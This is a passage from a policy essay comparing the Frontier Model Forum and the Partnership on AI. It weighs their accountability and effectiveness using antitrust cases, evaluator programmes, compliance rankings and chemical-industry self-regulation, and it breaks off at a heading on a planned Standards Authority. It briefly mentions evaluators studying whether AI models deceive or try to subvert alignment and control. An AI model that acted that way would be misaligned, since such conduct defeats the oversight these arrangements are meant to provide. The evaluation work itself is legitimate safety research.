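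The Forum could improve its scores without letting anyone new into the confidential channel. It could circulate drafts, publish the objections it received and appoint an independent panel to hear appeals. It could summarise the objections that rested on secret evidence about weapons or unpatched flaws. Readers who knew that two biologists had opposed a threshold, and roughly why, would know much more than they can learn from the finished briefs now.

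### The antimonopoly critique

Some critics think that fairer procedures would leave the main problem in place, because the companies writing the rules are too powerful. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a few firms dominate important parts of the AI industry and that governments should use the tools of antimonopoly law to regulate it. Lina Khan warned in 2023, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, that AI could entrench the large technology companies. Applied to private rulemaking, and joined to Justice Black's objection to the Guild, their concern becomes an argument like this:

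1. The largest developers define what counts as safe.
2. Meeting their definition costs small rivals more, relative to their size.
3. No public body reviews the definition.
4. So the largest developers can weaken their competitors in the name of safety, and no public body has a chance to stop them first.

The Forum's biosafety brief supports the claim about who defines safety, since the Forum built its core threshold from the policies of its six members. But other bodies also define safety. AISI tests models by its own methods, and legislators have set their own thresholds for which models to regulate.

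The claim about costs is strongest for a rule that requires the same expensive procedure from every company, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical set of safety tests costing $2 million would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Real costs may be lower for a company with fewer or less capable models, and free guidance can save a small developer from having to design its own tests.

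Congress gave stock exchanges a role in regulating their own members. Even so, in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the Court discussed in *Northwest*, the exchange lost its antitrust protection because it had cut off a non-member broker's connections without giving reasons or a hearing. No statute gives the Forum such a role, and no agency has to approve its briefs before they appear. The Forum has less power to abuse than the exchange had, but no regulator oversees how it uses its influence. The critique will apply more strongly to the planned Standards Authority if companies have to follow its rules.

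Defenders reply that advice binds no one, and this is mostly right for the Forum's briefs. A brief that lets each developer decide what "significant" help means is unlikely to bankrupt a start-up. The critique is therefore weak as an account of what the Forum has already done to competition, but stronger as a warning. The engineers' codes were advisory too, and Hydrolevel still suffered when a competitor used one against it.

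The other reply is that antitrust law already punishes abuse. Tripled damages are a serious deterrent, but lawsuits can be very slow. The steel makers packed the meeting in 1980, the trial began in 1985 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988, by which time the code had already accepted plastic conduit in all buildings. An AI developer shut out of a market for eight years would probably not survive to collect damages. Making lawsuits easier would create another problem. Justice Byron White, who dissented in Allied Tube, objected that people who help write safety codes would now face antitrust liability if their efforts harmed competition, and some might stay away.

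Antitrust law also protects much more against rules that are too strict for rivals than against rules that are too lenient for everyone. A developer that loses sales because of an unfair brief may be able to sue. The virologist who thinks the biosafety threshold is too lenient has lost no sales, and a lenient threshold shuts no competitor out of the market. Members can lawfully recommend too few safety measures, although they would risk breaking the law if they agreed not to go beyond what the brief recommends.

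## What each composition does to accountability

A developer does not break antitrust law by ignoring a recommendation it helped write. Whether it is held accountable depends on who finds out and what they can do.

### A missing evaluation

Suppose a developer belongs to both the Forum and the Partnership, and both bodies recommend testing new models for their ability to help novices make biological weapons. The developer is behind schedule and releases a model without running the test.

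If a developer skipped the test, its own staff would know. The Forum's other members might not, despite their information-sharing agreement, because the developer would have no findings to share. Nobody outside the company could tell from the lack of a published result whether it had skipped the test or kept the result secret, because the Forum's reporting tiers advise companies to keep some biological findings to themselves.

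The Partnership would know no more, because it relies on partners' own accounts of their work, and a developer would be unlikely to volunteer a case study about a test it had skipped.

Now suppose an employee tells a newspaper. The Forum's directors could ask the developer to explain itself, though one of the six would work for the developer. At the Partnership, the request could come from a director from the ACLU, which has no model of its own to protect. The virologist could only write a letter, unless her university had joined the Partnership, in which case she could raise the matter at a partner meeting. Neither body has published a rule requiring the developer to answer any of them.

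If the answer was poor, the Forum's members could argue that the developer no longer had the safety record that membership requires. But neither the Forum nor the Partnership has published a procedure for expelling members. A charity could resign from the Partnership in protest, as Access Now did over other complaints. The developer might dislike the publicity, but it would remain a member.

### Can developers hold one another to account?

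A body governed only by developers arguably cannot hold a developer to account. Accountability requires someone who is willing to question the developer and able to penalize it for a bad answer. In such a body, only other developers have that power, and they will not use it because each may be the next to miss a test.

The first step is close to Bovens's definition and hard to dispute. The second is true of votes but less true of influence. The Forum's executive director doesn't work for any member and could ask awkward questions, although he answers to the members' representatives.

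The last step is the most doubtful, because competitors also have reasons to watch one another. A careless member can embarrass the rest, and its rivals could benefit if it lost customers. Something similar happened at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. In August 2024, BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* relayed a Sunday Times report that members thought X's seat on the board was damaging the group because of Hamas's posts on X. X had left the board by March 2025 and gave up its membership that year. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), X left to concentrate on its own trust and safety work.

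So the members did notice and were concerned, but the public learned this from a newspaper. In its report, GIFCT thanks X for its contributions and doesn't mention a dispute. If the other companies pushed X out, they never explained why. Noticing a problem was also easier for them than it would be for the Forum's members, because anyone could see the posts on X, while a company's failure to run a test isn't visible.

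Antitrust law might also discourage the Forum's members from acting, because five companies that expelled a competitor could expect a lawsuit. Large developers in the same body could be too easy on each other and also, as the antimonopoly critics fear, too hard on small rivals. Developers can still discipline one another, but they have mixed motives for doing it and little reason to tell anyone else.

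Defenders of the Forum can reply that the law and the press should hold companies to account, while the Forum works out good methods. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a similar division of labour. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives differ from the public interest. They therefore want governments to make developers follow broad principles, with regulators and third parties closely monitoring compliance. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A developer that skipped its biological test might be breaking European law, regardless of the Forum's view.

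This is a good reply wherever such a law exists and someone enforces it. However, Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A regulator cannot penalise a company for a missing test it doesn't know about, and a newspaper needs a source, so someone still has to get the information out of the company.

Another reply is that a technical body need not be representative, which seems right for some of the Forum's work. Specialists can judge whether a virology test gives consistent results, and adding a consumer group to the board would not improve their answer. But how much extra risk of an epidemic people should accept is not a purely technical question, and the Forum's biosafety brief leaves it to each developer.

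Accountability does not depend on representation. A financial auditor represents nobody, but shareholders still learn from the audit because the auditor is independent of the company. The reply therefore answers a demand that every affected group have a seat on the Forum's board, but it does not justify having only developers' employees review a developer's conduct.

### What outside seats achieved elsewhere

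MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) offers evidence on whether outsiders with votes hold members to account more reliably than competitors do. It covers 40 international multistakeholder bodies that set standards affecting human rights, such as Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council. The project began at Harvard Law School in 2010, and over a decade its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and sat in on some of the bodies' meetings. All 40 had some way to assure the public that members followed the standards, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. The Partnership has published no such mechanism, so on paper these bodies had stronger oversight of their members than it does.

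MSI Integrity concluded that the 40 bodies had failed as a way of holding companies to account, even though outsiders had seats on them. Of the bodies that disclosed who governed them, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society, but only 13 per cent included the people whom the standards were meant to protect. Most of the 40 required no unannounced inspections, and only half of those that monitored their members published the monitoring reports online. Eighteen could discipline members, but seven of those did not list the members they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and of the 27 that had one, only seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints.

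The researchers' explanation fits the Partnership's board fairly well. Civil-society groups usually needed companies' support to pass a major reform, so doing nothing was the easiest course. They also had less money than the companies, and long procedures used it up. A company accused of breaking the rules could dispute the charge and delay a decision or, in the worst cases, leave.

The study's large gap, however, is that it could not compare these bodies with ones run by companies alone, which might have done even worse, because nearly all of them had seats for both sides. It also relied heavily on written procedures, and few of the bodies had tried to measure their own effects. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their impact on the people concerned in the previous five years. Farming, forestry and fishing made up 40 per cent of the sample, and only one body came from technology.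 MSI Integrity also had a cause of its own, because it was moving on to promote businesses that workers and communities control. These limits do not undermine the study's narrower finding that civil society can hold seats for years without obtaining inspections, published results or a working complaints procedure.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the only technology body in the sample, responded in a blog series that MSI Integrity ran with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He thought it premature to dismiss such bodies. He said their founders meant to supplement, not replace, governments that could not or would not act. He also argued that the four bodies he knew best had developed procedures that compel companies to show outside members what they have done. Freeman had sat on GNI's board for a decade, so he was defending his own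 work, but he accepted that direct benefits are hard to demonstrate. He also accepted that GNI looks only at how companies respond to government censorship and surveillance, not at how they moderate content or use customers' data themselves.

MSI Integrity also wanted such bodies to work alongside regulation, and it valued them as places to learn and build trust. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the existing procedures count as accountability, and GNI's own are a fair test case.

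### Two bodies from internet policy

GNI brings companies together with human-rights groups, investors and academics, and all four groups are represented on its board. It also arranges for outsiders to examine the companies. The examiners are law and accounting firms, according to Access Now's *Starting from the top*. They review a company's procedures and then how it handled particular cases.

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) covers 11 companies. The assessors examined thousands of pages of documents, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases. *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) contains a separate determination for each company, so readers are not limited to an industry average. The 11 included Google, Meta and Microsoft, so three of the Forum's six members have already let outsiders examine sensitive decisions,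 although on a different subject.

An assessor with these powers could ask our developer for the record of its biological test and interview the manager who approved the release. The board could then judge the company, with human-rights groups taking part, and publish its view. This is far more than either the Forum or the Partnership can do now.

The process would still be fairly gentle. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies withheld some information in the first round by invoking attorney–client privilege. The board works from confidential reports. In the 2015/16 round it found all five companies compliant, and the Global Network Initiative explained that compliance meant making "good faith efforts" to apply its principles and to improve over time. A developer that had a sensible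 testing policy but missed one test could well pass. After an assessment the board may recommend changes, which is a mild consequence for a company that does badly.

The public also sees less than the board does. Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* explains that GNI combines the cases it publishes and makes some anonymous so that companies can keep resisting excessive government demands. It lists public reports for 2013/14, 2015/16, 2018/19 and 2021/22. With two or three years between reports, our developer might have replaced the untested model twice before anyone asked about it.

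GIFCT, by contrast, has companies on its board and outsiders on an advisory committee. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent board seats as founders, and the wider membership, which has included Anthropic since 2025, can elect up to two more companies. Most committee members come from civil society, and the rest come from governments and international organisations. The committee gives some idea of how useful the Forum's promised advisory board might have been.

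GIFCT and its board may ignore the advice of its Independent Advisory Committee, but they must give the committee their reasons, according to the *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). This is a modest right, but it is more than the virologist has at the Forum. The committee also criticises GIFCT in public. In the same report, it followed up 31 recommendations from the previous year and praised progress on many of them, but complained that many of the new members were subsidiaries and that they did not include platforms with a lot of terrorist content.

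The committee has had less success in changing who holds power. In *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned, the consultancy BSR judged a board made up only of the founders unsustainable and recommended that GIFCT consider giving outsiders a share in decisions after two years. More than four years later the members elected Discord and Twitch to the board, which broadened it but left every vote with a company. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who may question them.

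A board made up of companies can still require some openness. GIFCT requires its members to publish regular transparency reports, and in 2025 three platforms produced their first while working with its membership staff. The Forum could likewise require each member to state publicly which of the recommended tests it had run on each new model, so that a developer that had skipped one would have to admit it or lie.

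An advisory committee like GIFCT's could demand to know why the Forum had tolerated the missing test, and it would get an answer. But GIFCT's governance page lists no power for its committee to inspect member companies, so such a committee would first have to learn about the missing test from the press. GNI's assessors could find the gap through their own inspections. This suggests that inspection matters more than seats for outsiders, but GNI has both, and its mixed board may be the reason companies put up with the inspections.

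### Inspection without membership

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies without giving them any vote. METR, which cannot join the Forum, was the first to get what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

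Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the companies they evaluate, and in particular to hold no equity in them and not to depend on them financially. One of its evaluators, SecureBio, has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic contributed. A single grant from a pooled fund hardly makes SecureBio dependent on Anthropic. But few organisations have the expertise to do this work, and the developers have funded some of them.

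METR soon used its position to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to Anthropic's internal data, an outsider could not have made that criticism with much authority. Neither the Forum nor the Partnership has published anything comparable about a named member.

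Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right is important because, without it, readers might have thought the report was complete.

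The terms had recently been weaker. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, they saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a reader of an approved review has to wonder whether other reviews were vetoed.

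OpenAI has started more cautiously. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

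OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same complaint but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The pilot could still expand to provide the access Altman promised.

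An evaluator with broad access could discover our developer's missing test before the model's release, while there was still time to run it. She could ask the responsible manager why it was missing and, under terms like METR's, tell the public about the omission. An evaluator with a narrower brief might miss it, since someone reviewing tests for deception has little reason to ask about viruses. A team that leaves after six weeks will also not see what the company releases later.

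An outside inspector who found that a test was missing could not force the developer to run it, but a regulator, customer or insurer could act on her report. On the evidence so far, the power to inspect and publish does more for accountability than a board seat. The Partnership's nine non-profit directors can vote but would learn of a missing test at Anthropic from the press, whereas METR could discover it directly, even without a vote.

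Board seats matter more when someone has to protect evaluators' power to inspect and report. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. Both companies have made public commitments, and Anthropic notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators, so withdrawing would be embarrassing. But a company that disliked a report could shorten the next visit or redact more of the next report, and an evaluator that wanted to be invited back might soften its criticism. If the Forum took over these arrangements and set common terms for all six members, every director voting on the terms would come from a company under inspection. A few outside directors with a veto over any cut in access would help, even if they never read a draft brief.

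## What each composition does to effectiveness

Even if outside directors protected inspectors and inspectors told the public the truth, models might not become any safer. Nobody has directly measured whether the Forum or the Partnership reduces risk. The closest evidence is a comparison of how well Forum members and other companies kept the same set of promises.

### The White House commitments

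Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company did internal red-teaming (attacking its own models to find their weaknesses). Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

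The six Forum members took the top six places, with a mean score of 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Members' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points against 11.4 for the others. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, got 66.7 per cent, and the highest-scoring non-member, IBM, got 53.3. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent and Apple came last with 13.3.

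Two of the 30 indicators arguably should not count, because members met them largely by belonging to the Forum. They covered sharing non-public information with other companies and taking part in a body that circulates information about risks. Members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the study's cut-off date, so their scores on these indicators seem generous. Without the two indicators, members average 72.6 per cent and non-members 42.1, and the gap narrows from 34 points to about 30.

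The gap was widest on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, where members met three quarters of the indicators and the other companies met a tenth. On red-teaming, members met two thirds and the others a sixth.

All these scores measure disclosure, and no indicator measures whether an accident or attack became less likely. A company that tested its models thoroughly but told nobody would score zero for testing, while a company that published alarming results and released the model anyway would get the point for reporting them. Because each score is yes or no, a weekend of red-teaming counts the same as six months of it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms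 prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Did membership cause the gap?

The Forum's admission rules would produce a gap like this even if joining had no effect on companies. Applicants must publish their safety guidelines and support outside research, and companies that do so will look better in a study of published documents.

Members also made their promises earlier. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6. Six of the first seven are now the Forum's members, so the effect of signing early is almost impossible to separate from that of joining the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average, so signing early was not enough to produce a high score. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most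 of its staff in March 2024.

Size explains less than one might expect. Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all very large, yet they averaged about 42 per cent, barely above the average for all outsiders. The kind of business probably matters more. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, all from companies now in the Forum. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models.

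Companies that had belonged to the Forum for longer scored higher, as might be expected if membership itself helped. The four founders averaged 78.3 per cent, while Amazon and Meta, which had belonged for only seven months at the cut-off, scored 66.7. But the founders may have cared more about safety from the start, which would also explain why they founded the Forum. Telling these explanations apart would require scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined, which the study does not have.

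The Forum may have had some effect, since it published guidance on safety frameworks that an engineer at a member company could use to argue for a test her managers had not planned. Still, the study is much better evidence that the Forum brought together companies that disclose a lot than that it caused them to disclose more.

### Newer rankings

Two later rankings also allow a comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and releasing their models. Two of its researchers had also worked on the White House study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports grades from seven outside experts for nine developers' safety practices, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table gives each group's average.

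| Ranking | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, end of 2024 (per cent) | 74.4 (six scored) | 40.7 (ten scored) |
| Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | 38.4 (five scored) | 42.1 (eight scored) |
| Safety index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | 2.07 (four scored) | 0.64 (five scored) |

Members scored slightly lower on transparency than non-members on average, but non-members' scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while the other five non-members averaged about 21. The five members all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

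Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, though the members' scores might suggest it. Anthropic and OpenAI, both members, got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. Meta had less in common with the other members than most of them had with one another.

The transparency index also offers a rough version of the missing before-and-after comparison, because its 2024 edition came out in the month that Amazon and Meta joined. A year later Amazon's score had fallen by two points and Meta's from 60 to 31. The other three members in the index also scored lower. Of the nine companies in both editions, only IBM and Writer improved, and neither is a member. There is therefore no sign that joining made Amazon or Meta more open, but one cannot conclude that it made Meta more secretive,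 because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged between editions.

The Forum does much better on the safety index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta took the first four places, in order, and the five companies outside the Forum took the last five. (Amazon and Microsoft were not on the list.) Part of the members' lead comes from answering the institute's survey. All four completed it, but the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only outsider that did, and one of the 37 indicators rewards taking part. The reviewers also told four of the five outsiders to publish a full safety framework, which the Forum requires of its members in some form. Mistral, one of those four, came last overall, so it would probably have struggled to meet the Forum's safety criterion, however capable its models are.

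The fifth outsider, xAI, had published a framework but still got an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was one of five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The other four were the graded Forum members. If xAI did this without belonging to the Forum, the law is more likely than membership to explain the fuller frameworks.

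The members also lead a weak field. No member scored above a C+ overall, and none got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. All four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

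This retreat is especially bad for the Forum. Each company has a reason not to pause until its rivals do, and companies usually form industry groups to solve this sort of problem. But antitrust worries have made the Forum's members wary of joint action, and a company that withdraws its pledge can still meet the admission rule on delays.

### The chemical industry's experience

Research on older industries has measured harm, which the AI rankings do not. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the chemical industry fell during the decade. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members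 described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which let the researchers follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and counted a factory as dirty only if it released more than expected for its size and type.

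King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong. Larger and better-known companies were too, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was not significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The safest reading is that they found no benefit to members' emissions, rather than that membership made companies worse.

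The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected companies outside it more than its members, by turning public attention towards them. If so, a comparison of members with non-members would miss part of its effect. The same could happen with the Forum, since any developer can follow its published briefs.

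The American version of Responsible Care was not especially weak. According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical associations in many countries did not even make it a condition of membership.

### When clubs attract laggards

A poor performer gains most from joining a club when outsiders cannot tell members apart. After an accident, a careless chemical company could cite its membership in Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Economists use the term adverse selection when the companies most eager to join are the ones the club least wants. A related problem is moral hazard, when a company stops making the effort after joining but remains a member.

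The AI rankings suggest that the Forum has largely avoided adverse selection, since its members are the companies with the better grades. By the logic of the chemical case, xAI should have had a lot to gain from joining, because a company with an F needs the reputation that membership gives more than Anthropic does. Either the admission criteria deter such companies or that reputation isn't worth much to them.

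Moral hazard looks like the bigger danger. The Forum checks applicants' records before admitting them, but it has published no procedure for expelling a member whose record gets worse. The weakened pause pledges show that a member's record can decline.

Penalties can help with both problems. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion could keep a programme from attracting the worst polluters. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the whole industry often shares the harm from one company's failure, so each company has less reason to spend its own money on preventing failures.

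Like expulsion, outside audits seem to work. A factory must pass one to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Potoski and Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that certified American factories reduced their pollution more than comparable uncertified ones. The factories did not have to publish the audits, so even private audits seem to have made a difference. Responsible Care did not require outside audits in the years that King and Lenox studied.

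American nuclear power companies had a stronger system. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants itself and had the backing of a government regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They argue that a club probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate and penalise individual companies. Like the Forum, the nuclear body had a small membership, but its members hardly competed with one another. AI developers compete fiercely, so they have more to gain from cutting corners and more reason to distrust a rival who proposes a penalty.

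A club may also fail to act when action is most needed. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments*, built a mathematical model in which self-regulators punish more when most members behave well, and governments punish more when many behave badly. They base this on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, whose penalties fell during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The model assumes this pattern, and a single fall in penalties is weak evidence for it. Still, it fits the Forum well, because four of the six members have weakened the same pledge, leaving no majority that could criticise them without embarrassment.

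Advisers without power are a poor substitute for penalties. The chemical association had a Public Advisory Panel of outsiders, and one of them wrote about it in *Environmental Ethics* after serving for seven years. He thought self-regulation could do the public some good but fell far short of what government regulation could achieve. The association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006. This is only one member's account, and the association had ended his service, but the two closures show how easily companies can end such an arrangement.

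### A strict six and a loose hundred

How much any club achieves depends on its coverage as well as its discipline. Open-weight models complicate the earlier formula for a body's effect, because an attacker whom one company blocks may turn to a model from a company outside the club. If a fraction *d* of the prevented harm comes back this way, then

effect = share of risk covered × cut per member × (1 − *d*).

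This example uses invented numbers to compare a strict group of six with a loose group of a hundred. The six each cut their risk by 20 per cent, because they inspect one another and expel members who cheat. The hundred each cut theirs by 5 per cent, because a larger and more varied group agrees only on easy steps.

| Situation | Strict six | Loose hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Outside models are weak, and nobody switches | 60% × 20% = 12% | 90% × 5% = 4.5% |
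| Outside models are capable and account for more of the risk | 30% × 20% = 6% | 90% × 5% = 4.5% |
| Blocked attackers also switch to outside models | 30% × 20% × 0.5 = 3% | 90% × 5% × 0.9 = 4.05% |

When outside models are weak, the strict group prevents far more harm than the hundred. The hundred cover one and a half times as much of the risk, so they would need two thirds of the strict group's risk reduction per member to match it, but they achieve only a quarter. The strict group still prevents more harm when capable open-weight models halve its coverage. It falls behind only when attackers also switch to outside models. In the last row, half of the harm it prevents comes back this way, compared with a tenth for the hundred, which include most of the developers an attacker might switch to. The hundred prevent more harm once about a third of the strict group's prevented harm comes back.

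How many attackers would switch depends on what they need. Someone who wants help with a phishing email can already use an open-weight model and will barely notice a member's safeguards, but an attacker who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have cannot switch yet. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so a dangerous hacking skill that a closed model gained in January would reach an open-weight model between May and August. The members' safeguards would give defenders those few months to fix the software that the skill could attack, which is useful only if they do it in time.

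Admitting the open-weight developers is the obvious remedy, but it may help less than their share of the risk suggests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI models while people are using them, mostly through the companies that host them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer escapes controls that depend on a host, and fine-tuning (training the model further) can remove safeguards built into the model. An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its risk reduction before release.

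If the six admit such a developer, which accounts for 20 per cent of the risk and can cut that share by 5 per cent, the group's effect rises by one percentage point, leaving switching aside. But if the six have to soften their rules to win its agreement, and the reduction in their own risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent, they lose 1.5 points on the 30 per cent they cover, and the larger group is less effective overall. If the reduction fell only to 18 per cent, they would lose 0.6 points and admission would be worth it. Separate rules for open-weight models would avoid the trade-off, provided that they were demanding in their own way.

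The strict six do not represent the Forum, which has no published penalties. A loose group of six is the worst combination in this arithmetic. If it accounted for 30 per cent of the risk and cut that share by 5 per cent, total risk would fall by 1.5 per cent before anyone switched. The Forum may do better than that when its members exchange jailbreaks, because they have a selfish reason to act on what they learn.

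Outsiders cannot measure the Frontier Model Forum's effect on its members' safety. The Forum says in its annual report that it played a key role in pioneering safety frameworks for frontier AI, and it lists the briefs and reports it has published on them. It does not identify a test that a member added or a release that a member delayed because of that work. Without revealing any secrets, it could publish how many shared vulnerabilities members confirmed in their own models and how long they took to fix them. An outside evaluator could also try the same set of old jailbreaks on members' and non-members' models. If members' models resisted the jailbreaks circulated through the Forum better than non-members' models did, but did no better against other jailbreaks of the same age, the Forum's information-sharing would be the likely reason.

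### Has the Partnership's guidance changed what companies do?

The best place to look for the Partnership's effect is synthetic media, the subject of its 2023 framework. In the White House study, the eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 83.9 per cent on labelling and tracing AI-generated content, the highest average for any commitment. OpenAI and Adobe, two of the framework's first supporters, got full marks.

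The Partnership may deserve some of the credit, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would do this work. Six of the eight also sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for documenting where images and recordings come from. The other two were Stability AI, which scored 75 per cent, and Apple, a longstanding member of the Partnership, which scored zero. In this small sample, helping to write the technical standard is more reliably associated with good practice than belonging to the Partnership.

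The overall scores show no clear pattern either. Apple, a partner, came last of the 16 companies, while Anthropic, which is not a partner, came second. This is a crude test, because the Partnership does not ask partners to meet a safety standard before they join, and much of its work is on subjects that the White House commitments barely cover.

Developers remain secretive about the effects of their models after release, another subject that the Partnership has studied. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies met, on average, only about a quarter of the transparency indicators on how people use their models, and not many more of those on the models' effects. Developers would still have to do much more to follow the Partnership's advice on this subject.

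The supporters' case studies describe what companies did about synthetic media, but a company may have planned the labels it describes before it heard of the framework. The Partnership could learn more with little effort by asking each new supporter to list, when it signs, which of its products already label AI-generated content, and to update the list a year later. Companies still considering the framework would be a useful comparison group if they agreed to provide the same lists.

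## When a members' body sets standards for others: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Neither the Forum nor the Partnership audits AI developers or decides who is qualified to audit them. Three of the Forum's six members want a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to take on some of this work. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. In early December there was no public sign of a launch.

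Most of what is known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, so the details may change.

### What the Standards Authority would do

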